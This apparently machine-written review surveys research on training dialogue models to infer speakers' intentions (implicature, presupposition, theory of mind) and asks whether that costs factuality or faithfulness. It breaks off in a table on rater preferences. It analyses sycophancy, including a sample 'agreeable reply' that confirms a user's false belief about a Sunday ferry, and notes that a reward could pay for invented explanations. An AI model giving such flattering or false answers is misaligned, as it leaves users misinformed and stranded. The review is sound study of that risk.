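# Training dialogue models to infer speakers' intentions, and whether it costs factuality or faithfulness

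## Speaker intentions, factuality and faithfulness

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Some do one job, such as taking restaurant bookings. Others are general chatbots that run on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. People rarely say everything they want, so the system has to work out what they mean. Its answers also have to be true, and when they draw on a document, the document should support them. Researchers disagree about whether training a model to infer what speakers mean makes its answers less true or less well supported.

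One view is that the goals conflict, because a model that learns to give people what they want may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Another is that understanding speakers helps a model be truthful, because it cannot correct a mistaken assumption that it fails to notice. A third is that any harm comes from the training data, not the goal itself, for instance when example answers contain claims that no source supports. Most of the evidence is indirect, because the main experiments train models to follow instructions, sound warm or agree with users' preferences, which is not quite the same as training them to infer intentions.

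### What a hearer has to work out

Someone who asks "Could you close the door?" usually wants the door closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry uses this example to show how far hearers go beyond the words, since they treat something in the form of a question as a request. Language models have failed on questions of this kind. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 "Have you seen my phone?" and it replied "Yes, I have seen your phone." A person would more likely have said where it was. The reply misses the goal of the question and is also false, since GPT-3 had seen no phone. But an answer that fit the goal, such as "It's in your bag", would have been made up, because the model had no information about where the phone was.

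Hearers often have to infer a whole claim that the speaker hasn't stated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. She hasn't said that she isn't going, and her sentence doesn't mean that, but Alan understands that she isn't. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it, and the hearer works it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperative.

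The term comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its accepted purpose calls for at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and put more specific rules, the maxims, under four headings:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
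- **Quality:** "Try to make your contribution one that is true", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry reports the general rule. In particular, do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Grice's own example shows how a hearer gets from these rules to an implicature. A is standing by a car that plainly won't move and tells a passer-by, B, that he is out of petrol. B says that there is a garage round the corner. A can then reason as follows:

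1. B has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. A has no reason to think that B is ignoring the maxims.
3. The remark would be irrelevant to A's problem unless B thought that the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell.
4. B knows that A can see this, and has done nothing to stop A from thinking it.
5. So B intends A to think it, or is at least willing to let him, and has implicated that A may be able to get petrol there.

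To work through the steps, A needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the situation and some background knowledge about garages, and must assume that B has all of this too. B could have cancelled the implicature by adding "but it shuts at six". The implicature can also be false while the sentence is true. If the garage round the corner has shut for the night, a fact-checker who looked only at B's words would still pass them, but A would walk there for nothing.

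Grice also saw that a speaker may be unable to satisfy every maxim at once. In his example, A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A, who would like to visit a friend there, asks where the friend lives. B answers "Somewhere in the South of France," which is less specific than A needs. The natural explanation is that B does not know the town and gives a less helpful answer rather than name one without evidence. A can therefore infer from the vagueness that B doesn't know more. Grice thought the rule against saying what you believe is false was more important than most of the others, and he allowed that the others might apply only once a speaker has satisfied it. On his account, a system that works out what someone wants and invents an answer to fit has not cooperated at all. This conceptual point does not settle whether a given kind of training preserves both helpfulness and truthfulness.

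Grice's theory has well-known difficulties as a method for getting from words to meanings. A speaker who says "Some athletes smoke" usually implicates that not all of them do, and the standard explanation is that he could have said "all" and chose not to. But he could also have said "several" or "13%", and nobody takes him to be denying those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's implicature entry concludes that the derivation looks convincing only because we already know the answer. It also objects that speakers can implicate things even when nobody presumes they are being cooperative. If a defendant is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery and replies that he took his mother to hospital that day, he implicates that he wasn't there, even if the prosecutor doesn't think he is trying to cooperate. Grice's steps therefore won't work as a program, because they explain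 inferences after the fact better than they predict them. A model has to learn from examples which inferences people draw.

### Presuppositions and mistaken beliefs

A presupposition is something an utterance takes for granted. "What is your dog called?" presupposes that you have a dog. Many ordinary words and constructions carry presuppositions, such as "stopped" in "China has stopped stockpiling metals", which presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) explains that the usual test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see whether the assumption remains. "It's the knave that stole the tarts", "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" all presuppose that somebody stole the tarts. Only the first implies that the knave did something illegal, so that is an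 ordinary consequence of the sentence rather than a presupposition.

Implicatures do not normally survive that test, and they are easier to take back. A speaker can say that the knave stole most of the tarts and then add that in fact he stole them all, but cannot add that there was no knave.

Presuppositions are useful to a dialogue system because they are evidence about what the user believes. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described them as conditions that a speaker would normally expect to be in the common ground, meaning what both parties treat as agreed. A false presupposition gives the system a chance to detect that the user is mistaken about something.

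An early paper on computer dialogue, Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, addressed this directly. Kaplan imagined a user asking a university database which students got an F in a course called CIS500 in spring 1977. The system returns an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed the course (no), how many people passed it (zero), and whether the university gave the course that term (no). All four answers are true, but the first three are useless because they don't tell the user that the course wasn't given. Kaplan called this "stonewalling" and argued that it is worse than unhelpful, since a respondent who doesn't correct a false assumption implicitly confirms it.

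His own program, CO-OP, used hand-written rules and no training. It treated "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" as a chain of linked sets: students, Fs, courses, Linguistics. If the full query found nothing, CO-OP ran each connected part of the chain as a separate query, and if there were no linguistics courses, it told the user so. This correction doesn't sacrifice truth, because it entails the literal answer that no students got Fs in linguistics courses. CO-OP could do this because it had a database to check each assumption against, whereas a chatbot answering open questions has to find out for itself which of the user's assumptions are false.

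A dialogue model will meet plenty of questions with false presuppositions. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found a false presupposition in roughly a quarter. Annotators judged whether the most upvoted comment under each question contradicted something the question assumed. One user asked "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", and the top commenter replied that it isn't stored at all. In a sample of 50 questions with false presuppositions, 30% had a false predicate like this one, 22% gave something a property it lacks, and another 22% assumed a false connection between facts, often a causal one. Only 6% assumed the existence of something that does not exist, the case philosophers traditionally start from. A list of trigger words would miss many of these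 false presuppositions.

The figure of a quarter depends on how one counts. Yu and colleagues note that another group working on the same forum found 10%, because it left out questions that a comment had rejected only in part. They also put the share below 5% in a widely used, heavily filtered set of questions. People go to this forum to ask about things that confuse them, so the rate among chatbot users could well differ.

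To notice the mistake, the system must keep the speaker's beliefs separate from its own. In *A Model of Plan Inference*, Pollack criticised earlier programs that inferred a speaker's intentions while assuming that speaker and hearer believed the same things about the actions in question. Such a program has no principled way to answer someone whose plan cannot work. Similarly, a modern model that represents the user's belief to understand the question might carry that belief over into its answer.

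### Three senses of "intent"

Suppose a user asks a small island's travel chatbot: "I'm visiting my sister on the island this Sunday. What time does the last ferry back leave?" The chatbot has a complete timetable with two entries. Ferries run from Monday to Saturday, and the last one back leaves at 18:30. A bus crosses the causeway every day, and the last one back leaves at 21:40. The user wrongly believes that a ferry runs on Sunday.

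In a task-oriented system, which does a fixed set of jobs, an "intent" is a label. The software chooses one from a list for each message, here perhaps "ask departure time", and fills in details such as the day and the means of transport. It succeeds if its label matches the one a human annotator chose, so it can succeed here without addressing the mistake.

In the Gricean tradition, intent is what a speaker means by an utterance. For example, a user who asks about Sunday's last ferry wants to know when it leaves, but she also conveys that she needs to get home that evening and assumes that there is a ferry. This is the sense of intent that matters for intention modelling, which is inferring what a speaker means, wants or believes from their words and the context.

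Writers on AI also use "intent" to mean what the user would want on reflection if she knew the relevant facts. For example, she would have asked about the bus if she had known about the timetable. Annotators can't determine this kind of intent from a transcript with any certainty, because it depends on what she would say in a situation that hasn't arisen.

Whether serving a speaker's intentions can conflict with telling the truth depends partly on which of these senses is used. If intent means what the speaker would want on reflection, the conflict disappears almost by definition. Hardly anyone would want, on reflection, to wait on a quay for a ferry that doesn't exist, so a false answer about the ferry fails to serve that intent. A system can, however, fully understand what a speaker meant and still answer falsely, so only when intent is used in that sense can an experiment test for a conflict.

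### Factuality, faithfulness and honesty

A statement is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world, and faithful if a given source, such as a document or the dialogue itself, supports it. The literature does not always distinguish the two, so a reported gain in "faithfulness" could be a gain in either. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the input for tasks like summarising and translating, but as correctness about the world for open-ended tasks like writing news articles.

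Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, give a formal definition. Their paper introduces a collection of dialogues in which a bot answers a person's questions from short Wikipedia passages. Let *u* be the bot's utterance and *K* the set of knowledge sentences it has at that turn. Then *u* is faithful to *K* if and only if there is a set Γ such that

Γ ⊆ *K*, Γ ≠ ∅ and Γ ⊨ *u*.

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that *u* is true on every interpretation on which all the sentences in Γ are true. In words, some non-empty part of the supplied knowledge must entail what the bot says.

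Faithfulness doesn't require *K* to be true. According to one FaithDial passage, waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean, but also in lakes and rivers. Suppose an editor had wrongly shortened this to "only in the ocean". A bot that said "You can only surf in the ocean" would then be faithful to the passage but wrong. If it correctly said "You can surf on some rivers", it would be unfaithful.

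Replies that are true but unsupported are common. Li and colleagues describe a news passage saying that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. A summary adding that China has started trials would be true, but the passage does not say so. They call such additions factual hallucinations, and report earlier findings that more than half of the unsupported entities that summarising models added were factual. Extra background can make a summary more useful, but it still counts as a faithfulness error.

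Taken literally, the FaithDial definition is too loose in some cases and too strict in others. If *K* contains two sentences that contradict each other, a Γ that includes both entails everything, so any reply counts as faithful. But in one of the paper's model replies, the bot says it can't surf because it is a virtual bot. The source passage only describes what surfing is and entails nothing about bots, so this reply would count as unfaithful. The annotators evidently applied a looser and more sensible standard than the formula.

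Another gap in the definition matters more for inferring intentions. The set-up includes the dialogue history, but the condition refers only to *K*, so what the user has said does not count as support. Adding the history to *K* would help only partly, because implicatures are typically not entailments. Barb's remark about work, for example, does not entail that she will miss the party. A strict entailment test would therefore count a model's report that she wasn't coming as unfaithful. It would do the same for a circumstantial inference, which is a plausible claim drawn from hints that no part of the dialogue directly supports.

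A model is honest when its statements match what it represents as true, so a model that has picked up a wrong date and repeats it is honest but mistaken. Grice's category of Quality covers factuality, honesty and faithfulness. Its general rule, to aim at truth, corresponds to factuality, and its rule against saying what you believe is false corresponds to honesty. Its rule about having adequate evidence comes close to faithfulness, except that a person's evidence can come from anywhere, not only from a given source. Honesty is much the hardest of the three to measure because a transcript does not show what a model represents as true.

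Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. One would expect a model to be sycophantic if it learned to track what users believe and want without learning when to contradict them.

### Three training methods

After a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers mostly adjust it in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they change the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce example responses to given prompts. Some of the instruction-tuned models that Ruis and colleagues test were trained this way, using written task instructions as prompts. In preference optimisation, developers supply pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on these pairs and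 measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from drifting too far from it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. None of these procedures includes a term for truth, so they train a model to be truthful only if the people who write the examples, judge the pairs or design the reward take truth into account.

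### Four replies to one question

The chatbot might answer the question about the Sunday ferry in any of these ways:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention understood** | *The correcting reply:* "There's no ferry on Sundays. The bus over the causeway does run, and the last one back leaves at 21:40." | *The agreeable reply:* "18:30, so you'll have the whole afternoon with your sister." |
| **Intention missed** | *The stonewalling reply:* "No ferry leaves the island after 18:30." | *The stray reply:* "The first ferry to the island on Sunday leaves at 07:15." |

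The stonewalling reply is true every day, including Sunday, and the timetable entails it. But it also implicates that a ferry runs on Sunday at 18:30 or a little before, and the user will turn up for it. A test of factuality or faithfulness that checks only literal meaning scores this reply the same as the correcting one.

The agreeable reply picks up what the user meant, including the afternoon with her sister, but also accepts her mistake about the ferry. It is harder to say whether the reply is sycophantic in the full sense, because its wording doesn't show whether the model checked the day. The model may represent that no ferry runs on Sundays and go along with her anyway, which would make the reply dishonest as well as false, or it may never have checked. A model could also understand her completely and tell her there is no ferry, but wrongly give 23:10 as the time of the last bus, because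 modelling the speaker does not supply bus times.

Even the correcting reply is accurate only if its source is. If the bus company moved its last departure to 20:10 yesterday and nobody updated the timetable, the reply is still faithful to the timetable but no longer true.

On the Saturday before the trip, the user can't tell which of these replies is right. If asked to pick the best one, she might well choose the agreeable reply, which answers her question and is nice about her sister. A developer who used that choice for preference optimisation would be training the model to give a reply that would leave her stranded on the quay.

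## How dialogue models are trained to infer what speakers mean

Transcripts record what people said but usually not what they meant, so researchers often have annotators label the meanings. For example, annotators might label an indirect answer as a "no", and training makes the model more likely to do the same. General chatbots also learn about meaning less directly, from written instructions and from people's choices between whole replies.

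### Instructions and conversations

In an early study, Ruis and colleagues compared models with different kinds of training on 600 exchanges in which the response implies yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to her party and he responds "I have to work". They gave most of the models two versions of each exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes", and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right version a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

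Models with only their initial training on text scored between 51% and 61% in the main comparison. BlenderBot, which had further training on conversations, scored 53.4%. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks with written instructions, helped when each example had its own instruction but not when all the examples in a dataset shared one. T0 and Flan-T5, whose shared instructions were written by annotators, scored 55.6% and 60.8%. OpenAI's models, tuned with an instruction for each example, scored between 70.6% and 81.8%, with GPT-4 the highest. A model from the company Cohere with the same kind of tuning scored only 60.2%, but rose to 72.8% when the prompt included one solved example.

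Models learned little about implied meaning from conversations, possibly because people who understand an implicature rarely spell it out. When Juan implies that he isn't coming, Esther is more likely to reply "Shame, next time then" than "So you aren't coming", so a model trained to predict her reply gets only indirect evidence of what Juan meant.

The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the models differed in much more than their tuning. BlenderBot had 2.7 billion parameters, and base models many times that size also did little better than guessing. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its models or exactly how it trained them. I think the result is a reason to look at example-level instructions, but it doesn't prove that dialogue data are useless.

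### Indirect answers with reasons

Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained models on implicature itself. They started with Circa, a collection of yes/no questions with indirect answers that people had labelled by meaning. They then added answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote to questions from Circa and from the dataset that Ruis and colleagues had used, for a total of about 45,500 training examples.

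Each example also came with two short pieces of reasoning, which the paper calls thoughts. GPT-4o mini wrote the preferred thought, a line explaining why the correct label fits, after being given the question, the answer and that label. When the researchers tried to get a bad explanation by supplying the wrong label, the model usually justified the correct one anyway. So a linguist wrote 50 templates that imitate a misunderstanding, for instance by treating a relevant remark as a failure to answer, and the researchers picked one at random for each example.

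In one of their test exchanges, Y is thinking of buying a flat in New York, and X asks "Is it crowded and busy in that area?" Y responds "It never sleeps." A good output would reason that a place that never sleeps is busy at all hours, and then give the correct label, "yes". A bad one would reason that Y has offered related information without answering the question, and then give "no".

In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees only the good output. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

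*L* = −Σ log π(*g*ₜ | *x*, *g*₁, …, *g*ₜ₋₁).

Here *x* is the prompt, which contains the task description and the exchange, and *g*ₜ is the token (a word or part of a word) at position *t* in the output. The model, π, assigns probability π(*g*ₜ | …) to the correct next token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over every token in the reasoning and the label. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.2 after the reasoning, that token adds 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds 0.22.

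DPO uses both outputs. Its loss is

*L* = −E[log σ(βψ(*G*⁺) − βψ(*G*⁻))], where ψ(*G*) = log(π(*G* | *x*) / π₀(*G* | *x*)).

*G*⁺ is the preferred output and *G*⁻ is the rejected one, and each includes the reasoning and the label. π₀ is the frozen copy of the starting model, so ψ(*G*) measures how much more or less probable *G* has become since training began. E is the average over the training pairs. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that controls how far the model can usefully move from its starting point.

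The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into the probability that one option is preferred to another. If the preferred output has reward *R*⁺ and the other has reward *R*⁻, that probability is σ(*R*⁺ − *R*⁻). DPO replaces the reward with βψ, so it needs no separate model to score outputs.

Take the New York exchange with β = 0.1 and some invented probabilities:

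1. At the start the trained model and the frozen copy are identical, so both values of ψ are 0. σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693.
2. After some training, suppose the "yes" output is three times as probable as it was, and the "no" output a fifth as probable. Then ψ(*G*⁺) = log 3 = 1.10 and ψ(*G*⁻) = log(1/5) = −1.61.
3. The difference is 2.71, which β reduces to 0.271. σ(0.271) is 0.567, and the loss falls to 0.567. (The two numbers happen to agree here.)

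The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of ψ. If the "yes" output had instead become half as probable and the "no" output a thirtieth as probable, the ratio between the changes would still be 15 and the loss would still be 0.567, even though the model had become less likely to produce the good output. Sravanthi and colleagues cite related earlier work that found DPO is better at teaching a model to avoid rejected responses than to produce preferred ones.

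Neither loss depends on whether that part of New York is crowded. If Y were exaggerating and the flat were on a quiet street, the correct label would still be "yes", because that is what Y conveyed.

### What the reasoning added

The three models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Sravanthi and colleagues compared training on labels alone with training on labels and reasoning. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines how often a model's "yes" and "no" verdicts are correct with how many of the true cases of each it finds. These are the averages over three test sets:

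| Model | Before training | Supervised, labels | Supervised, with reasoning | DPO, labels | DPO, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

The paper's headline figure is an 11.12% improvement in accuracy from reasoning. This is roughly the average of six changes in F1 relative to label-only training, which range from a rise of 37.5 points to a fall of 4.3. The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline, because supervised training on labels had made Llama worse than it was before. The other five changes average just under 6 points. The best result is still impressive, since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model matched an untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 93.1.

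Reasoning helped supervised fine-tuning more than it helped DPO. Sravanthi and colleagues suggest that supervised training can change the model more freely, while DPO keeps it close to its starting point. The data may also contribute to the difference, because the preferred reasoning discusses the particular exchange while the rejected reasoning comes from 50 stock templates. DPO could therefore lower its loss by training the model to avoid the templates' wording, without teaching it much about implicature.

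But the content of the reasoning matters. When the researchers swapped in the incorrect reasoning, F1 after supervised training fell to as low as 2%, while the DPO models lost about 25% to 30%. In the normal set-up, GPT-4o mini judged Gemma's reasoning to be right in 96% of the cases where Gemma's verdict was right and 29% of the cases where it was wrong. For example, when asked whether someone who had "a number of things to do this weekend" had big plans, the model reasoned that they probably had significant commitments but then answered "no".

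Training also improved Gemma's performance on tests of skills other than reading indirect answers, including presupposition and deixis, which is the use of words such as "here" and "you" whose reference depends on the situation. On the deixis test, supervised training with reasoning raised F1 from 15.8 to 69.3. On presupposition, F1 rose from 17.4 to 44.3 with the same method and to 51.5 with DPO with reasoning. Scores on tests that mostly involved figurative language changed much less. The paper's 16.10% figure for transfer is the average gain over label-only training across all these tests, so it combines a very large improvement in one area with very small ones in others.

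The presupposition result looks weaker when measured by macro recall, the share of each class that the model finds, averaged over the classes. Supervised training on reasoning raised it only from 50.6% to 57.6%. If the test has two possible answers, as seems likely from the scores, a model that always gave the same answer would get 50%. Much of the rise in F1 could then come from the model no longer favouring one answer. Recognising that "What is your dog called?" assumes there is a dog also does not require the model to check whether there is one.

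The preferred reasoning in this study came from a stronger model, but *PragReST* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. The model generates its own training problems, with no human labels for pragmatic meaning. Training on a filtered set of these problems teaches it counterfactual reasoning, which considers what would have happened otherwise. Hearers seem to do something similar when they ask why a speaker said "some" and not "all". To test whether the counterfactual part helps, the researchers also trained a matched version with a generic instruction to reason about pragmatics.

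### Rewarding the correct intent

Reinforcement learning can train a model without an example of good reasoning for every case. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a small model that infers a user's intent and passes it to a larger model, which does the task. The small model outputs a label and an explanation. It can work from the current context alone or first look up the user's past behavior.

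In this study, an intent is a label from a fixed list. The first dataset has 8,383 lines of scripted dialogue with 30 intents covering goals and attitudes. The second has 3,184 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with seven reasons for posting. The third has 3,297 passages that readers highlighted in articles, with 12 kinds of information they might have wanted, such as a definition of a term.

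Training began with supervised fine-tuning on examples from a larger model and continued with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO the model makes several attempts at the same case, here eight, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each attempt earned 1 point for following the required format and 1 for the correct label. A further term rewarded a good decision about whether to consult the user's history. If α is the share of the eight attempts that got the label right, this term was:

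- α for a correct answer without the history, and −(1 − α) for a wrong one
- 1 − α for a correct answer with the history, and −α for a wrong one.

Suppose six of the eight attempts are correct, so α = 0.75. A correct attempt earns 2.75 points if it didn't use the history and 2.25 if it did. A wrong attempt earns 0.75 without the history and 0.25 with it. The model therefore learns to skip the history when the case is easy. When few attempts succeed, α is low and using the history earns more.

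Across three models and three datasets, the full method was 1.67 to 6.58 percentage points more accurate than the same reinforcement learning without the extra term. With the strongest model, its accuracy was 51.5% on highlighted passages, 69.7% on dialogue and 79.6% on Weibo. But reinforcement learning without the extra term did worse than plain supervised training on labels in five of the nine comparisons, so rewarding the correct intent did not reliably improve accuracy by itself, at least from the starting point that Liu and colleagues used.

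When the larger model wrote the supervised examples, an automatic step checked that each explanation was faithful to the context and the retrieved records. The reinforcement learning stage had no such check, so an attempt with the right label and a well-formatted but invented explanation would have received the full reward.

### Training on beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Researchers test it with stories in which somebody misses an event and so has a false belief about it. These stories are useful for training because the answers are easy to check automatically. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used such stories to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the required format earned 0.1. They took 900 examples from each of three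 datasets and trained seven versions of the model, each on a different combination of the datasets.

The trained models did very well on the kind of question they had practised. FANToM is a dataset of conversations that people join and leave, so not everyone hears everything. Training on FANToM alone raised accuracy on its false-belief questions from 27% to 91.5%. The researchers then had the model list everyone who knew a given fact in the same kind of conversation. The untrained model scored 43% when told to reason step by step, and the trained one scored 40.9%. On OpenToM, a benchmark kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

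Another dataset, HiToM, suggests what the models had learned instead. Its questions have different orders. A first-order question asks what one character thinks, and a fourth-order question asks what A thinks that B thinks that C thinks that D thinks. Accuracy depended on the order in a strange way:

| Orders in training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
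| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Fourth only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

People find the fourth-order questions much harder, and the untrained model also did much worse on them. After training on only the first three orders, the model did best on the fourth. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had learned patterns in the templates that generate the stories, and that these patterns become more useful as the questions get longer. This seems right to me, particularly since training on the fourth order alone nearly halved the score on the simplest questions.

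The study covers one small model and fairly little data, so it doesn't show that larger models would fail in the same way. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested commercial reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. These models coped better with reworded and altered versions of theory-of-mind tests. In one classic test, the researchers asked about the actual state of the world before asking what a character believed about it. A chatbot needs to make the same distinction when its user is mistaken. The researchers attribute the improvement to the models finding correct solutions more reliably, and doubt that the models reason about minds in a new way. Because they compared finished products, their results can't show how much the reinforcement learning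 contributed.

Poor transfer also makes it harder to tell whether understanding people trades off against truthfulness. If a model became less accurate after training like Sarangi and Salam's, researchers couldn't attribute the loss to its understanding of people, because it might have learned only templates.

### What people's preferences teach

Most of the training that teaches a chatbot to infer intent probably doesn't use intent labels. Suppose a user writes "My flight lands at 11pm, is there anything to eat near the airport?" One reply lists the best-known restaurants nearby, and another lists places that stay open after midnight. A rater will probably choose the second, because the user evidently wants to eat after landing. Preference optimisation then makes replies of that kind more likely. Instruction tuning can teach the same thing if the people who write the example responses answer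 what the user meant. Developers can also train a model to ask a clarifying question when it can't tell what the user means.

However, the rater's choice is a crude signal. It reflects tone, length and apparent accuracy as well as how well the reply fits what the user wanted, and the training data record only which reply the rater chose.

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied how this general training affects models' ability to infer intentions. They tested 22 models after initial training, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation. Each test item contains two replies that convey much the same thing in different ways. For example, a man asked whether he is going to the gym might say that he has been slacking and needs to catch up, or he might say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what the speaker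 meant by each reply and why he might prefer it. GPT-4.1 compared the explanation with a reference that GPT-4o had written and three annotators had approved.

Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, whereas Ruis and colleagues found near-random scores. Scores generally rose with each training stage, reaching 8 or higher after DPO. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, the judge preferred the supervised model's explanation to the base model's in 73.1% of comparisons, and the DPO model's to the supervised model's in 80.2%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the judge instead preferred the base model's explanation to the supervised model's in 56.7% of comparisons, but the model surpassed the base model after DPO.

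It is unclear how much of this improvement reflects better understanding, because preference training also teaches models to write the kind of answer that judges like, and a fluent explanation may score well partly for its style. Yu and colleagues checked a subset against human ratings and found good agreement, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.85, but people can favour fluent explanations too. *PUB* (2024), a benchmark of pragmatics tasks, found a smaller effect, with chat versions of Llama only slightly ahead of the base models on most tasks.

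Preference optimisation can also be used to train pragmatics. According to Sravanthi and colleagues, *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that preference-based training worked better than supervised fine-tuning when the data contained labels without reasoning. Sravanthi and colleagues found the same with label-only data for all three models, but the advantage mostly disappeared when they added reasoning.

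### The missing test of factuality

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model to recover implicatures and then tests whether what it says in conversation has become less true or less faithful to its sources. The studies above mostly couldn't have detected such a change. Sravanthi and colleagues scored judgments about meaning or the relation between sentences. Liu and colleagues' main comparisons used accuracy and F1 on intent labels, and Sarangi and Salam counted correct answers about stories. Yu and colleagues examined longer text, but they scored how well it explained a speaker's intentions, and their training was not specifically about intentions.

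Sarangi and Salam mixed factual questions about the stories into their training data to stop the model from treating every question as a puzzle about beliefs. Their paper reports only combined scores, but separate scores on the factual questions before and after training would have shown whether the model kept the facts of a story apart from its characters' beliefs.

Sravanthi and colleagues mention hallucination once. When they trained Gemma on Circa without the synthetic data, F1 fell to 20.2 for supervised training on labels and to 39.9 for DPO with reasoning. They attribute the drops to illegible outputs with "very high hallucination", but don't measure the hallucination or say whether it included false claims about the world. With the same data, supervised training with reasoning still scored 84.2, so training on implicature doesn't always have this effect.

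They also describe β in the DPO loss as protecting against the loss of prior knowledge, but they don't test whether their models retain that knowledge. A test would be useful because their best model came from supervised fine-tuning, which has no such term.

Wu and colleagues' study may come closest to answering whether this training reduces factuality or faithfulness. Yu and colleagues describe its finding as a possible "free lunch" for pragmatic competence, which suggests that the model improved without getting much worse elsewhere. Even if scores on general benchmarks held steady, that would only partly answer the question, because a model can keep its knowledge and still go along with a user who is wrong.

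A direct test would evaluate the same model before and after training on implicature, using factual questions, conversations based on a source document, and conversations with a mistaken user. It would also need a comparison model with the same amount of training on something unrelated, since any fine-tuning can change a model's answers. Researchers have measured how instruction tuning affects faithfulness, but instruction tuning changes too much at once for those results to isolate the effect of training on implicature.

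## The view that the two goals conflict

A model that can tell what a user hopes to hear is able to please her as well as help her. The case for a conflict is that ordinary training pushes the model towards pleasing her, even when that means telling her something false. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Training rewards replies that fit the wish the model has inferred.
2. Whoever scores the replies often cannot check whether they are true.
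3. Some false replies fit the wish better than any true reply does.
4. So training makes those false replies more likely.

The agreeable reply about the Sunday ferry fits this pattern, since the user might well rate it highly on Saturday, before she could find out that no ferry would come. But some of the premises hold better than others, and they hold only for some kinds of training.

### What raters reward

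Premise 1 doesn't describe every way of training a model to infer intentions. When researchers train a model on implicature, they score it on whether it gives the correct label, for example that "I have to work" means no, rather than on whether its answer pleases anyone. So the argument doesn't apply to that kind of training.

This view applies to training on people's judgments of whole replies, where the score can reflect anything a rater likes. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, scores replies by predicting which ones people would prefer.

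In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what makes people prefer one reply to another. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

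Agreement is often the right response, of course, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore graded the validity of the user's claim as well as how far each reply agreed with it. They looked at HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' replies, and in Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

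| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
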